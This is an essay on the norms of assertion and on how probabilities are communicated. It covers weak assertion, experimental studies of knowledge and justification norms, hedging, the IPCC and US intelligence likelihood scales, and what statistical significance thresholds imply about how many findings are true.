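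These examples pose a new problem for the Lockean thesis. Liam gives Chinese food a 25% chance, the same as Claire's chance of winning, but it would be strange for him to say "I think he'll bring Chinese". If it is rational to believe that Claire will win but not that the food will be Chinese, no single probability threshold can separate the two cases. Rational belief seems to depend on how a possibility compares with its rivals. Claire is 500 times as likely to win as anyone else, while Chinese food is less than half as likely as Indian.

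Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre thought that assertion requires more than belief. Liam can say of John, "I think he'll bring Indian, but I'm not sure", whereas "He'll bring Indian, but I'm not sure" sounds wrong. Mandelkern and Dorst disagree, and point out that weak assertions are common. If someone asks what John will bring, Liam can say "He'll bring Indian. That's his favorite." If someone asks who will win the lottery, a colleague can answer "It'll be Claire". If 98 people have accepted an invitation to a gala and each has an independent 1% chance of not turning up, the chance that all of them will come is only 37%. Still, "Ninety-eight" seems a good answer to "How many guests will there be?" This is the preface paradox again, except that here the speaker asserts the conjunction, that all 98 will come.

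The way people ask for and report assertions supports the same conclusion. People ordinarily ask "What do you think will happen in the election?" to get an answer like "Joe will win", while "What are you certain of about the election?" would probably get a dull answer. Someone who hears Liam say "He'll bring Indian" can report that Liam thinks so, but it would be odd to report on that basis alone that Liam is certain.

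### Trading accuracy for informativeness

Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that people sometimes assert things that are probably false because they are trying to be both accurate and informative, and these goals conflict. "He'll bring some kind of food" is certain to be true but useless to someone choosing which wine to buy. "He'll bring Indian" is much more useful if it's true, but much more likely to be false.

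A simple scoring scheme shows how the balance between accuracy and informativeness can shift. A false answer earns nothing, and a true answer earns 1 point, multiplied by a fixed factor once for each of the four cuisines it rules out. A factor of 1 means the speaker cares only about accuracy, and larger factors mean they care more about being informative. The table gives the expected score of each answer.

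| Liam's answer | Probability | Factor of 1 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 100% | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Indian, Chinese or Thai | 95% | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.9 |
| Indian or Chinese | 80% | 0.80 | **1.15** | 3.2 |
| Indian | 55% | 0.55 | 0.95 | **4.4** |

Liam's credences are the same in every column, but the best answer changes from a safe one to a specific one as information becomes more valuable. "Chinese" is never the best answer, because it rules out as many cuisines as "Indian" but is less likely to be true.

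These cases can also be described in terms of the error penalty, L = t/(1 − t). Flatly asserting something with a 25% chance of being true is worthwhile only if a mistake is less than a third as bad as a right answer is good. That may well be true in office gossip about a lottery, but it could hardly be true for someone who needs an inhaler. The scheme with a fixed reward of 1 point assumed that the speaker had already chosen which claim to consider, whereas the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness also covers the choice among more and less specific claims.

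### Replies about Moore's sentences

If assertion is so weak, we need another explanation for why "He'll bring Indian, but I don't know that he will" sounds wrong. Mandelkern and Dorst use a game show example to argue that the knowledge norm doesn't explain it. The host asks when the Seven Years' War started, and the contestant says they know only that it was in the 1700s. The host tells them to guess, and they say "The war started in 1760." (It started in 1756.) Everyone knows that the contestant doesn't know, and nobody minds the answer. But the contestant still can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." If the short answer is acceptable without knowledge, lack of knowledge can't be what makes the longer sentence unacceptable.

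They also point to sentences that deny a state stronger than knowledge, such as "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life on it", which sounds wrong too. By the reasoning that supports the knowledge norm, people should assert only what they would bet their lives on, but almost nobody follows that rule when telling someone where the squash is in a supermarket.

Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that a speaker must act as if they were certain, but only while making the assertion. That would explain why the contestant can say "The war started in 1760" and then add that they don't know whether this is right, because the admission comes in a separate sentence, after the pretense is over. Orders behave similarly, since "Close the door! I don't know if you will" is odd even though people often give orders without knowing whether anyone will obey. Mandelkern and Dorst admit that they can't say why such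 a rule should exist, and that for now it does little more than describe the pattern. The game show is good evidence against the simplest version of Williamson's argument, but Moore's sentences still lack a satisfying explanation.

### Are these only guesses?

Supporters of stronger norms, including Matthew Benton and Peter van Elswyk, reply that Liam and the contestant are predicting or guessing rather than asserting, and that predictions and guesses have looser rules. This fits the contestant's case well, because the host has just told them to guess.

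Mandelkern and Dorst would accept a word other than "assertion", but they want a way to tell guesses from assertions that doesn't mention the rules in dispute. Otherwise, anyone could protect the knowledge norm by calling every counterexample a guess. They also reject the idea that "He'll bring Indian" is short for "I think he'll bring Indian", because Liam can add "but I don't know" to the longer sentence but not to the shorter one. Some weak assertions are about the past, as when people argue about who won an election after the polls close but before anyone has counted the votes.

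Mandelkern and Dorst are right that the grammar doesn't separate the two acts. But the listener in these examples usually has some other sign that the speaker is guessing. The host asks for a guess, the colleague asks who will win a draw that hasn't happened, and nobody expects Liam to have inside information about dinner. A friend who asks whether the pharmacy is open has no such sign, since pharmacies keep regular hours and the speaker may well know them. Mandelkern and Dorst discuss a similar case, in which someone who urgently needs to deposit a check asks whether the bank is open, and "It's open" is a bad answer from a speaker who isn't sure. They explain that a speaker who says "I think it's open" warns the listener that they don't know, while a speaker who says "It's open" leaves that possibility unmentioned.

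The examples are good evidence that people may flatly state a best guess when everyone can tell it is a guess, but not that they may do so when the listener would take it for knowledge.

### What ordinary speakers accept

Since these arguments rely on what sounds right, researchers have asked people without philosophical training for their judgments. In an influential 2013 experiment, John Turri told participants about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps a very accurate inventory. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Half the participants read that the inventory was right, and half read that this was one of its rare mistakes. Turri then asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. When the inventory was right, 3% said no, compared with more than 80% when it was wrong. Maria's evidence was the same in both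 cases, so the result seems to show that people require assertions to be true, as both the truth norm and the knowledge norm do.

Kneer (2018), in *The norm of assertion*, suspected that the word "should" was affecting the answers. A wedding guest may be permitted to wear jeans even if it isn't true that they should. In the first of Kneer's four experiments, with 337 participants, June reads the time from a station clock and a friend asks her the time. In one version, the clock has stopped but happens to show the right time. Only 38% of those who got the "should" question thought June knew the time, but 95% thought she should say it. When the stopped clock was wrong, 65% still said she should give the time it showed, and 85% said it was appropriate or permitted to do so. An experiment about a friend's car gave similar results.

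In *No Knowledge Required*, Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel argue that speakers need justified belief, but neither truth nor knowledge, to assert a claim. They tested the case of Maria's watch again. According to Graham, when they asked whether Maria "should" tell her guest that she has the watch, they got much the same result as Turri. When they asked whether she was "permitted" to, most participants said yes. The table gives the share of participants who approved of a false statement in each experiment.

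| Study | Story | Wording | Approved of the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuter and Brössel | Watch | Should | 19% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Watch | Permitted | 77% |
| Kneer | Clock | Should | 65% |
| Kneer | Clock | Appropriate or permitted | 85% |
| Kneer | Car | Should | 65% |
| Kneer | Car | Appropriate | 90% |

In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri (2021) objects that the comparison wasn't fair because Reuter and Brössel changed more than one word. In their version, for example, Maria has already answered the guest, and participants could choose from three replies instead of two. Reuter and Brössel had also suggested that Turri's original result came from telling people that the inventory was imperfect. Turri tested this with 210 participants and found that leaving out the sentence about the inventory made no difference. Overall, 93% said that Maria should tell her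 guest she has the watch when that was true, and 19% when it was false. Turri also says that a follow-up study removed a flaw from Kneer's experiments and again found that people require assertions to be true.

That replication shows that the original result is solid, but not what the participants meant by "should". Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann asked their own participants about this. Graham reports that 89% of them said that Maria should not claim to have the watch when she doesn't. When half of these people had to choose a reason, 64% said that she would break no rule but would fail in her intention to tell the truth, and 35% said that she would also break a rule. So most seem to have been judging whether the answer would achieve what Maria wanted. They knew that the inventory was wrong, and "no" is sensible advice for someone about to make a mistake.

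Marsili and Wiegmann then had Maria give the false answer and asked about it afterward, when it was too late for advice. Of 200 participants, 155 accepted her answer. Perhaps they were only excusing her, as supporters of the knowledge norm would predict. Turri had found that people do confuse excusing an action with judging it permissible. When a driver is speeding because of a faulty speedometer, about half of participants deny that the driver is doing anything incorrect, but more than 90% agree that the driver broke a rule if they can add that it was inadvertent. Marsili and Wiegmann offered the 155 a similar choice, and 139 said that Maria hadn't broken a rule. With a different wording, about a quarter of those who called her answer permissible chose the excuse. Excusing therefore accounts for some of the approval, but probably not most of it.

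These results count against requiring truth or knowledge for permission to assert, and another of Kneer's experiments counts against treating mere belief as enough. A woman at an airport asks Carlos where the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. When he had read this on the departures board, 93% of participants approved. When he had only a hunch, 16% approved, although 85% agreed that he believed it. This also suggests that weak assertion has limits. Carlos is free to guess, but the woman will act on his answer and can't tell that it's a guess.

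Justified belief fits the data best, but ordinary speakers, unlike many philosophers, don't use "justified" only for the quality of someone's evidence. Turri asked another 399 people whether Maria's evidence justified her in saying that she had the watch. Given a choice between yes and no, 98% said yes when she had it, but only 40% did when she didn't. Their answers also depended on the wording. When the choice was between "actually does justify" and "only seems to justify", 83% chose the first when she had the watch and 10% when she didn't.

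Graham concludes that the best assertions express knowledge but that permissible ones need less, a view that Turri once held and later abandoned. This view accounts for most of these results, including the difference between "should" and "permitted". However, the speakers in these stories rely on a clock, an inventory, a departures board or long familiarity with a friend's car, except for Carlos when he has only a hunch. None of them relies on odds alone, so the experiments don't show whether people would let a lottery player say "My ticket lost".

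### Do higher stakes change what a speaker knows?

Suppose the speaker, Ben and Carla all read the Sunday opening hours on the pharmacy's door last week, and each is 99% sure that it's open. Ben still wants toothpaste. Carla's asthma is now so bad that the harm of a wasted trip to the nearer pharmacy would be 999 times the benefit of finding it open, so she should go there only if the probability that it's open is above 0.999. Most people would say that Ben knows the pharmacy is open. Does Carla also know this?

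Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend the principle that someone who knows a claim can properly act on it. Carla can't properly act on the claim that the pharmacy is open, so on this principle she doesn't know it, even though she read the same sign as Ben. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view pragmatic encroachment, because it makes knowledge depend partly on practical matters.

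The view is less helpful about what the speaker should say. The stakes that matter are those of the person whose knowledge is in question, and the speaker isn't going to the pharmacy. The speaker can therefore know that the pharmacy is open, and the knowledge norm lets them say so to Carla, who might then make a trip she shouldn't. A supporter could reply that a friend who cares about Carla shares her stakes, but that reply wouldn't apply to an indifferent stranger who had read the same sign.

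Keith DeRose thinks the meaning of "know" changes between the two conversations. In a conversation about toothpaste, the speaker can truly say "I know it's open", but in a conversation about Carla's inhaler, the word sets a higher standard, which the speaker doesn't meet. Since DeRose also accepts a version of the knowledge norm, this explains why the flat answer is wrong for Carla even though the speaker has nothing at stake. *Certainty and Assertion* argues instead that assertion requires certainty, and that the standard for certainty depends on the context while the standard for knowledge doesn't. The speaker would then still know it's open when talking to Carla, but wouldn't be entitled to assert it.

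Alternatively, higher stakes may change only what people should do and say. Hill and Schechter hold that practical reasoning has more to do with rational degrees of belief than with knowledge. In Hawthorne's example, someone has paid a dollar for one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 prize. They reason that the ticket will lose, so keeping it will get them nothing, so they should sell it for a penny. Hawthorne thinks this reasoning is bad because they don't know that the ticket will lose. But the probabilities are enough to show the mistake, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $5,000 is worth 50 cents on average. Similarly, Carla should use the other pharmacy because 99% is less than 99.9%, whether or not she knows that the nearer one is open.

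This is the simplest explanation of the pharmacy case, because the evidence and the consequences of error already determine what Carla should do and explain why the speaker should tell her more than "It's open". But it implies that a speaker could truthfully tell Carla "I know it's open, but don't count on it", which sounds almost as odd as one of Moore's sentences.

Stakes don't explain the lottery case. Someone idly wondering about a stranger's ticket loses nothing by being wrong, but many people would still deny that this person knows the ticket lost.

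## How do people report a probability without asserting the claim?

The lottery player who shouldn't say "My ticket lost" can say "My ticket almost certainly lost", and few people would object. A speaker who is 80% sure the pharmacy is open can say "It's open, I think" or "There's an 80% chance it's open". Either way, the speaker shares what they have learned without presenting the claim as known. A speaker who adds "I think" still offers the claim that the pharmacy is open, but with less commitment, while one who gives the percentage commits fully to a claim about how likely it is to be open.

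### What a hedge does

*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) divides hedges into two groups. Attitudinal hedges, such as "I think" and "I suspect", show that the speaker's attitude to the claim is weak. Evidential hedges, such as "reportedly" and "perhaps", show that the claim rests on a kind of evidence people usually consider unreliable. Not every qualifier is a hedge, since "Frankly, it's open" commits the speaker as much as "It's open" does.

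The same words can hedge a claim in one conversation and report a probability in another. If a friend asks "Is the pharmacy open?" and the speaker answers "It's probably open", the word "probably" softens the claim that the pharmacy is open, and a bystander can disagree by saying "No, it's shut." If the friend asks "How likely is it to be open?", the same reply is an unhedged claim about a probability, and a bystander who disagreed would say something like "No, it hardly ever opens on Sundays."

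Benton and van Elswyk use the knowledge norm to explain why a hedge softens a claim. If a flat statement presents the speaker as knowing, a hedge presents them as merely thinking or guessing, and they are responsible only for being in that weaker position. This explains why "It's open, I believe, but I don't know that it is" sounds fine, while "It's open, I believe; indeed, I know it is" sounds odd, since someone who knows has no reason to hedge.

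But if "It's open, I guess" counts as an assertion, the knowledge norm forbids it, even though a speaker who admits to guessing has done nothing wrong. Benton and van Elswyk suggest that defenders of the norm could treat hedged statements as a different kind of act, like conjectures. Those defenders would then need many kinds of act, perhaps one for every degree of support a speaker can have. A looser norm that requires only supporting reasons could cover both flat and hedged statements, but it wouldn't explain what a speaker avoids by hedging. Benton and van Elswyk don't choose between the two approaches.

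Hedges also bear on the idea that belief is a kind of inner assertion. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle argue in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief* that belief requires less than assertion does. Their evidence is that "It's open, I believe" is a weaker statement than "It's open". If people should believe only what they know, as some philosophers hold, the two statements would commit the speaker to the same thing, and adding "I believe" would be as pointless as adding "I know".

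Some defenders of the stricter view reply that "believe" has a second, weaker meaning in hedges, something like "am fairly confident". Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle answer with an example in which Anna says, "The talk was about population ethics, I believe." Someone later asked to list what Anna believes can include that the talk was about population ethics, without adding that she believes it only in a special sense.

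They use the same test against the justified-belief norm, the view that assertion requires only reasonable belief. "It's open, I reasonably believe" is weaker than "It's open", though on this view both commit the speaker to the same thing. This is awkward for the norm that did best in the experiments with ordinary speakers. A defender could reply that mentioning a belief reminds the listener that beliefs can be false, which might weaken the statement even if the standard for making it is the same.

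Common hedges convey little about how likely a claim is. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle cite a count of hedging phrases in American speech in which "I think" made up 68% and "I guess" 28.6%. Liam can say "I think he'll bring Indian" when he considers it 55% likely, and someone else might say "I think it's open" when they consider it 95% likely. When Carla hears "I think it's open", she learns that the speaker may be wrong, but not whether the probability is high enough for her to risk the trip.

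### What entitles someone to say "80%"?

The speaker could give Carla the information she needs by stating a probability, but "There's an 80% chance it's open" is itself a flat assertion. She can ask "How do you know?", and the speaker can retreat to "Well, I think it's about 80%". So assertions of probability also need a standard for when a speaker may properly make them.

The easiest standard to meet is honesty, which requires only that 80% be the speaker's real credence. Proper scoring rules reward this kind of honesty. But if the statement only described the speaker's state of mind, a sincere speaker could hardly be wrong, and someone who said "80%" wouldn't be disagreeing with someone who said "30%". In practice, the two would argue about opening hours. An honest credence can also rest on a hunch, which most people rejected as a basis for telling a traveler which gate to go to.

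A stricter standard requires the speaker's evidence to support their credence. Someone who has found the pharmacy open on 80 of the last 100 Sundays meets this standard, but someone who made up the figure does not. The standard also explains the argument about opening hours, because the two speakers disagree about what the evidence supports.

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a credence can itself be knowledge. On this view, someone can know that the pharmacy is probably open, much as they can know that it's open. The knowledge norm then applies to probabilities too, so a speaker should say "80%" only if their 80% credence is knowledge. This explains why a lottery player can say that their ticket almost certainly lost but shouldn't say that it lost, since they know only the first.

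A speaker can have good evidence for a probability without knowing it, if the figure is right only by luck. Suppose someone counted 100 Sundays at the wrong branch of a chain by mistake, and the branch they meant to count happens to open equally often. Their evidence supports 80%, and 80% is a good figure for the intended branch, but this kind of luck usually rules out knowledge. Under Moss's standard, the statement would be improper, though the speaker has no way of noticing. The evidential standard is more useful in practice, because a speaker can follow it by asking what the figure is based on and checking how well their past figures have matched the outcomes.

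Both standards are hard to meet for an exact figure. Five Sundays are too few to distinguish an 80% chance from a 75% chance. A range such as "between 60% and 95%" is easier to support but gives the listener less information, so the speaker has to trade accuracy against informativeness, as Liam did when he chose between "Indian" and "Indian or Chinese". Institutions that publish many uncertain judgments often use ranges and attach a word to each one.

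### Kent's problem and two official scales

In 1951, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, discovered that people can agree on a phrase for a probability while understanding it to mean different odds. Kent's office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds this meant, Kent said about 65/35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. In the 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed fixed meanings for such words. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points.

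Two current systems follow the same idea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses the definitions in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015).

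| Climate panel's term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

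The scales give different meanings to the same words. An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "likely" to a climate author. At 60%, the analyst would say "likely", while the climate author would say "about as likely as not" or use an optional term, "more likely than not". The pharmacy's 80% is on the boundary between two of the analyst's terms.

The climate panel's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Readers will usually assume that a writer who chose "likely" didn't think "very likely" was justified, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. The analysts' ranges share only their endpoints and exclude probabilities below 1% and above 99%. Analysts may instead use a parallel set of terms, such as "probable" and "remote", but ODNI strongly discourages mixing the two sets in one document.

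Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to give a full probability distribution or a range such as 90–95%, instead of a term from the table, when there is enough information. They also warn authors against using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. The phrase means that the chance is between a third and two-thirds, and someone who has no idea whether a river will flood has no basis for saying that.

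### Do readers take the words as intended?

Defining a probability word only helps if readers apply the definition. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The answers differed substantially from the official definitions, even when readers had them available, and also depended on readers' views about climate change.

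*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) repeated the test with 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, which can lead to wrong decisions. For example, if a town should build a flood barrier whenever the chance of a flood is above 80%, and its council takes "very likely" to mean 75%, the council will wrongly decide against the barrier.

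Putting the range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' answers closer to the definitions and helped them tell the terms apart. Wintle and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect for the intelligence scale in *Verbal probabilities*, an online experiment with 924 participants. On average, 32% of interpretations matched the scale when participants saw no definitions, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets after each term. Interpretations did not improve substantially when participants could open a table of definitions in a new window or see the range by moving the mouse over the word.

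So numbers help mainly when readers can't avoid seeing them. A third of the interpretations were still wrong with the range printed in the sentence, perhaps because some people gave their own view of the event instead of the writer's. The experiments also tested members of the public, whereas officials who read such reports every week may learn the definitions.

The panel's guidance has long acknowledged part of the problem. Mastrandrea and colleagues mention evidence that readers interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. A decision-maker needs to keep probability and severity separate. The threshold for acting already allows for the harm, so a reader who also adjusts the probability counts the harm twice.

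### Separating the probability from the evidence for it

Both institutions ask authors to describe the strength of their evidence as well as the probability. This is close to Keynes's distinction between the probability of a claim and the weight of the evidence behind it.

The climate panel rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high. It combines these ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", without a fixed formula, so the same ratings can lead to different levels. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. Unlike "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%, "high confidence" doesn't mean a high probability that the finding is true.

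How much the authors know determines what they may report:

- If scientists understand a quantity poorly or can't measure it, the authors describe only the evidence and agreement.
- If the authors know whether the quantity will rise or fall, but not by how much, they give a confidence level where possible.
- If the authors can give a range for the quantity, they add the probability that it lies in that range where possible.
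- If the authors can work out a full probability distribution, they present that.

The panel's authors should have "high" or "very high" confidence before they give the probability of an event or a full distribution, and they then needn't state that confidence. An informed reader can therefore take a bare "very likely" from the panel to mean that the probability is at least 90% and that the evidence for it is strong. This is a demanding version of the evidential standard for asserting a probability. A friend can say "80%" after five Sundays at the pharmacy, but the panel's authors would normally need much more evidence before publishing a likelihood.

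The panel adopted common rules because its three working groups had expressed uncertainty in different ways. In the fourth assessment, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), one group described evidence and agreement, another combined confidence with likelihood, and the third mostly used likelihood. But Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports criticism that authors applied the 2010 rules inconsistently in the fifth assessment, and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed authors and found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than other experts did.

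Readers have trouble with the confidence levels too. A commentator in Future Earth's *Medium confusion* complained that "(medium confidence)" at the end of a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that". If so, a label meant to describe the evidence works as an ordinary hedge.

The rules are still in use in the panel's current seventh assessment. *Background material* (IPCC, 2026), a briefing by the organizers of a February 2026 workshop, cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements, though the panel has not endorsed the briefing. One aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by a fixed method, could improve the assessment of uncertainty. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch et al., 2026) proposes basing confidence on such reviews when the question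 is whether a climate policy worked. It says that confidence statements now often rest on expert judgment that others can't replicate.

### Why analysts may not write "high confidence" and "likely" together

Directive 203 requires analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment, but forbids them to put the likelihood and the confidence level in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks the rule, because a hurried reader may merge the two and conclude that an attack is very likely. The analyst should instead write "An attack is likely. We have high confidence in this judgment because several independent sources support it."

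National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, traces the rule to complaints from senior officials. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs had included confidence levels without explaining them. A 2004 law and a 2007 version of the directive then required analysts to express confidence, but the directive didn't define the term. Officials had trouble following statements that combined confidence with likelihood, so in 2013 a deputy director ordered the writers of the most senior products to separate the two. The 2015 directive extended the rule to all the agencies.

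Stating probability and confidence in separate sentences hasn't ended the confusion, because agencies still disagree about what a confidence level measures. All emphasized the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. According to National Intelligence University, analysts seem to choose "moderate" confidence by default for most products.

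The two judgments are also hard to separate fully, because whether low confidence fits a high probability depends partly on how common the event is. The university's paper calls it nonsensical to write that an imaginary country, Sylvania, "almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then admit to low confidence. That criticism is fair, because invasions are rare and it takes strong evidence to make one almost certain. But "Sylvania almost certainly won't invade tomorrow" could be reasonable even if the analyst knows very little about Sylvania's plans, because countries seldom invade their neighbors on any given day.

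### When a finding needs no qualifier

The climate panel also has guidance on when to leave probabilities out. Mastrandrea and colleagues say it may be appropriate to state a finding as fact when "evidence and understanding are overwhelming". The panel's 2021 report did so by calling it unequivocal that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

This rule doesn't set a probability above which authors can drop the qualifier. "Virtually certain" already covers 99% to 100%, so a flat statement requires more than a higher probability. Authors also have to understand why the finding is true. A ticket in a lottery with ten million tickets would be "virtually certain" to lose, but nobody has overwhelming evidence about which ticket the organizers drew. On this point the panel's practice is closer to the knowledge norm than to the points scheme, which would allow a flat assertion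 at any high enough probability.

The intelligence directive tells analysts to distinguish the information they have collected from the judgments they base on it, and to express uncertainty about the major judgments. It also forbids them to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so they can't stay silent or write so vaguely that no outcome would contradict them.

### Do precise figures suggest too much evidence?

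Many people who accept "likely" are uneasy about "77%". A figure that precise usually comes from counting or measuring, so a listener may assume the speaker has done that. If the speaker has been to the pharmacy on only five Sundays, "77%" is misleading even if it is their honest best guess. National Intelligence University reports that critics object to labels too, saying that confidence levels convey false precision.

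One objection is that rounding loses information. Under the Brier score, stating p when the real credence is q adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty. If the speaker's credences are spread evenly over a range of width w and the speaker always states the midpoint, the average added penalty is w²/12. Rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points adds about 0.0008. Replacing every credence in the analysts' "likely" range, 55–80%, with its midpoint adds about 0.005 to the average penalty of about 0.21 for a speaker who gives each figure exactly.

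This loss is small but measurable in real forecasts. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts about world politics from a forecasting tournament and rounded them to match common verbal scales, including the one recommended for intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points detectably reduced the accuracy of the best forecasters but caused no clear loss for ordinary ones. Rounding to the nearest 5 caused no detectable loss even for the best. How much information the extra digits carry therefore depends on the forecaster's skill, and the difference between 77% and 78% is probably too small for anyone to detect.

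Some losses can also be large even when the average loss is small. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers chances of both one in a hundred and one in a million, which could require very different precautions. Rounding errors also grow when people multiply probabilities. If a disaster requires three steps, each with a 12% chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is about 0.17%. Rounding each step to 10% gives 0.1%, which is more than 40% too low.

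A listener may still overestimate the evidence behind a probability, but rounding the number is a poor way to warn them, because round numbers can also be exact. If a speaker says only "50%", the listener can't tell whether the number describes a coin toss or is a guess about whether Joe is at a party.

Giving the best figure and describing the evidence separately is clearer. After five Sundays, the speaker can say "80%, but I've only been there five times". They could also give the standard error, which measures how far a sample estimate typically falls from the true rate. It is about 18 percentage points for five independent visits and 4 points for 100. Where there's nothing to count, the speaker can say how far they expect the figure to move with more research, as in "80%, but an hour's reading could easily take me to 60% or 95%."

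The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried something similar in 1976, using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the source material. It ended the experiment, although some later reports still gave numerical odds. Two ratings for every claim take time to write and read, but a note about the evidence can be more useful than a more precise number. Learning that a phone call would settle the question helps Carla much more than hearing "82%" instead of "80%".

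## When does science state a finding as established?

The climate panel's authors may state a finding as fact when they judge the evidence overwhelming. Many experimental scientists instead call a result "statistically significant" if it passes a fixed numerical threshold. Readers often take this to mean that the finding is true or very probably true. The threshold affects the probability that the finding is true but doesn't measure it.

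### What a significance threshold controls

Suppose researchers are testing whether a new drug lowers blood pressure. They start from the null hypothesis, which is that the drug does nothing, and calculate the p-value, which is how often a useless drug would produce data at least as extreme as theirs. If the p-value is below their threshold, usually 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis and report an effect. With a threshold of 0.05, about 1 in 20 useless drugs will pass the test.

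The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the drug is useless, not the probability that the drug is useless. If a coin lands heads five times in a row, the p-value is about 0.03, because a fair coin does this once in 32 attempts. But someone who has just taken the coin out of their pocket should still be nearly certain that it's fair, since trick coins are so rare.

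Two more numbers determine how many significant findings are true. The prior odds are the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the effect is real. One estimate for psychology experiments puts the prior odds at about 1 to 10. Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses at those odds, so that 100 are true and 1,000 are false. With a power of 80%, they find 80 of the real effects. At a threshold of 0.05, they also get 50 false positives, so 80 of their 130 significant findings are true, or about 62%.

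| Threshold and sample size | Real effects found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 1,000 | Significant findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 0.005, with about 70% more participants | 80 | 5 | 94% |
| 0.005, with no more participants | 50 | 5 | 91% |

If R is the prior odds and α the threshold, the share of significant findings that are true is

(power × R) / (power × R + α).

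The prior odds matter as much as the threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, 94% of significant findings would be true if half of the hypotheses were true, but fewer than 2% would be if only one hypothesis were true for every 1,000 false ones.

Someone who states all 130 findings as facts gets 80 right and 50 wrong. Under the points scheme, they gain points overall only if an error loses less than 1.6 times as many points as a right assertion gains. At a significance threshold of 0.005, with the larger samples, that limit rises to 16 times.

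The 62% is also an average over strong and weak results, and a result that barely reaches significance is much less reliable. Under fairly standard assumptions, a p-value of exactly 0.05 means that the data are at most about 3.4 times as probable if the effect is real as if it isn't. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 10 by 3.4 gives odds of about 1 to 3, so the chance that such a finding is true is at most about 25%.

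These figures assume that researchers decide on one analysis and report it whatever it shows. Some try several analyses until one gives a significant result, which is called p-hacking. If this raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%, there would be 200 false alarms alongside the 80 real effects, and only 29% of significant findings would be true.

### Why fields use different thresholds

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced 0.05 in the 1920s as a convenient cutoff for p-values. In 2018, 72 researchers proposed that fields using it require 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and call results between the two "suggestive". They argued that a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence and that the cutoff lets through too many false findings, as in the worked example.

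Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that an alpha, or threshold, of 0.005 would be just as arbitrary. The evidence from repeated experiments is suggestive at best. In a large project that repeated psychology studies, 23 of 47 original findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 11 of 45 between 0.005 and 0.05. But p-hacked results tend to fall just under 0.05, so some of that gap may come from bad practice rather than weaker evidence. Lakens and colleagues also say that nobody has good enough data to estimate the prior odds, or has made clear which set of hypotheses those odds describe.

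Lakens and colleagues also worry that if budgets don't grow, spending 70% more on each original study will leave less money for repeating other people's work. Researchers may also avoid studying patients with rare conditions and rely even more on students and online volunteers. Lakens and colleagues want researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant" and to justify their own threshold before collecting data, ideally by weighing the good and bad consequences of each kind of error. In animal research, for example, the number of animals used counts as a drawback, and the best threshold could be above 0.05.

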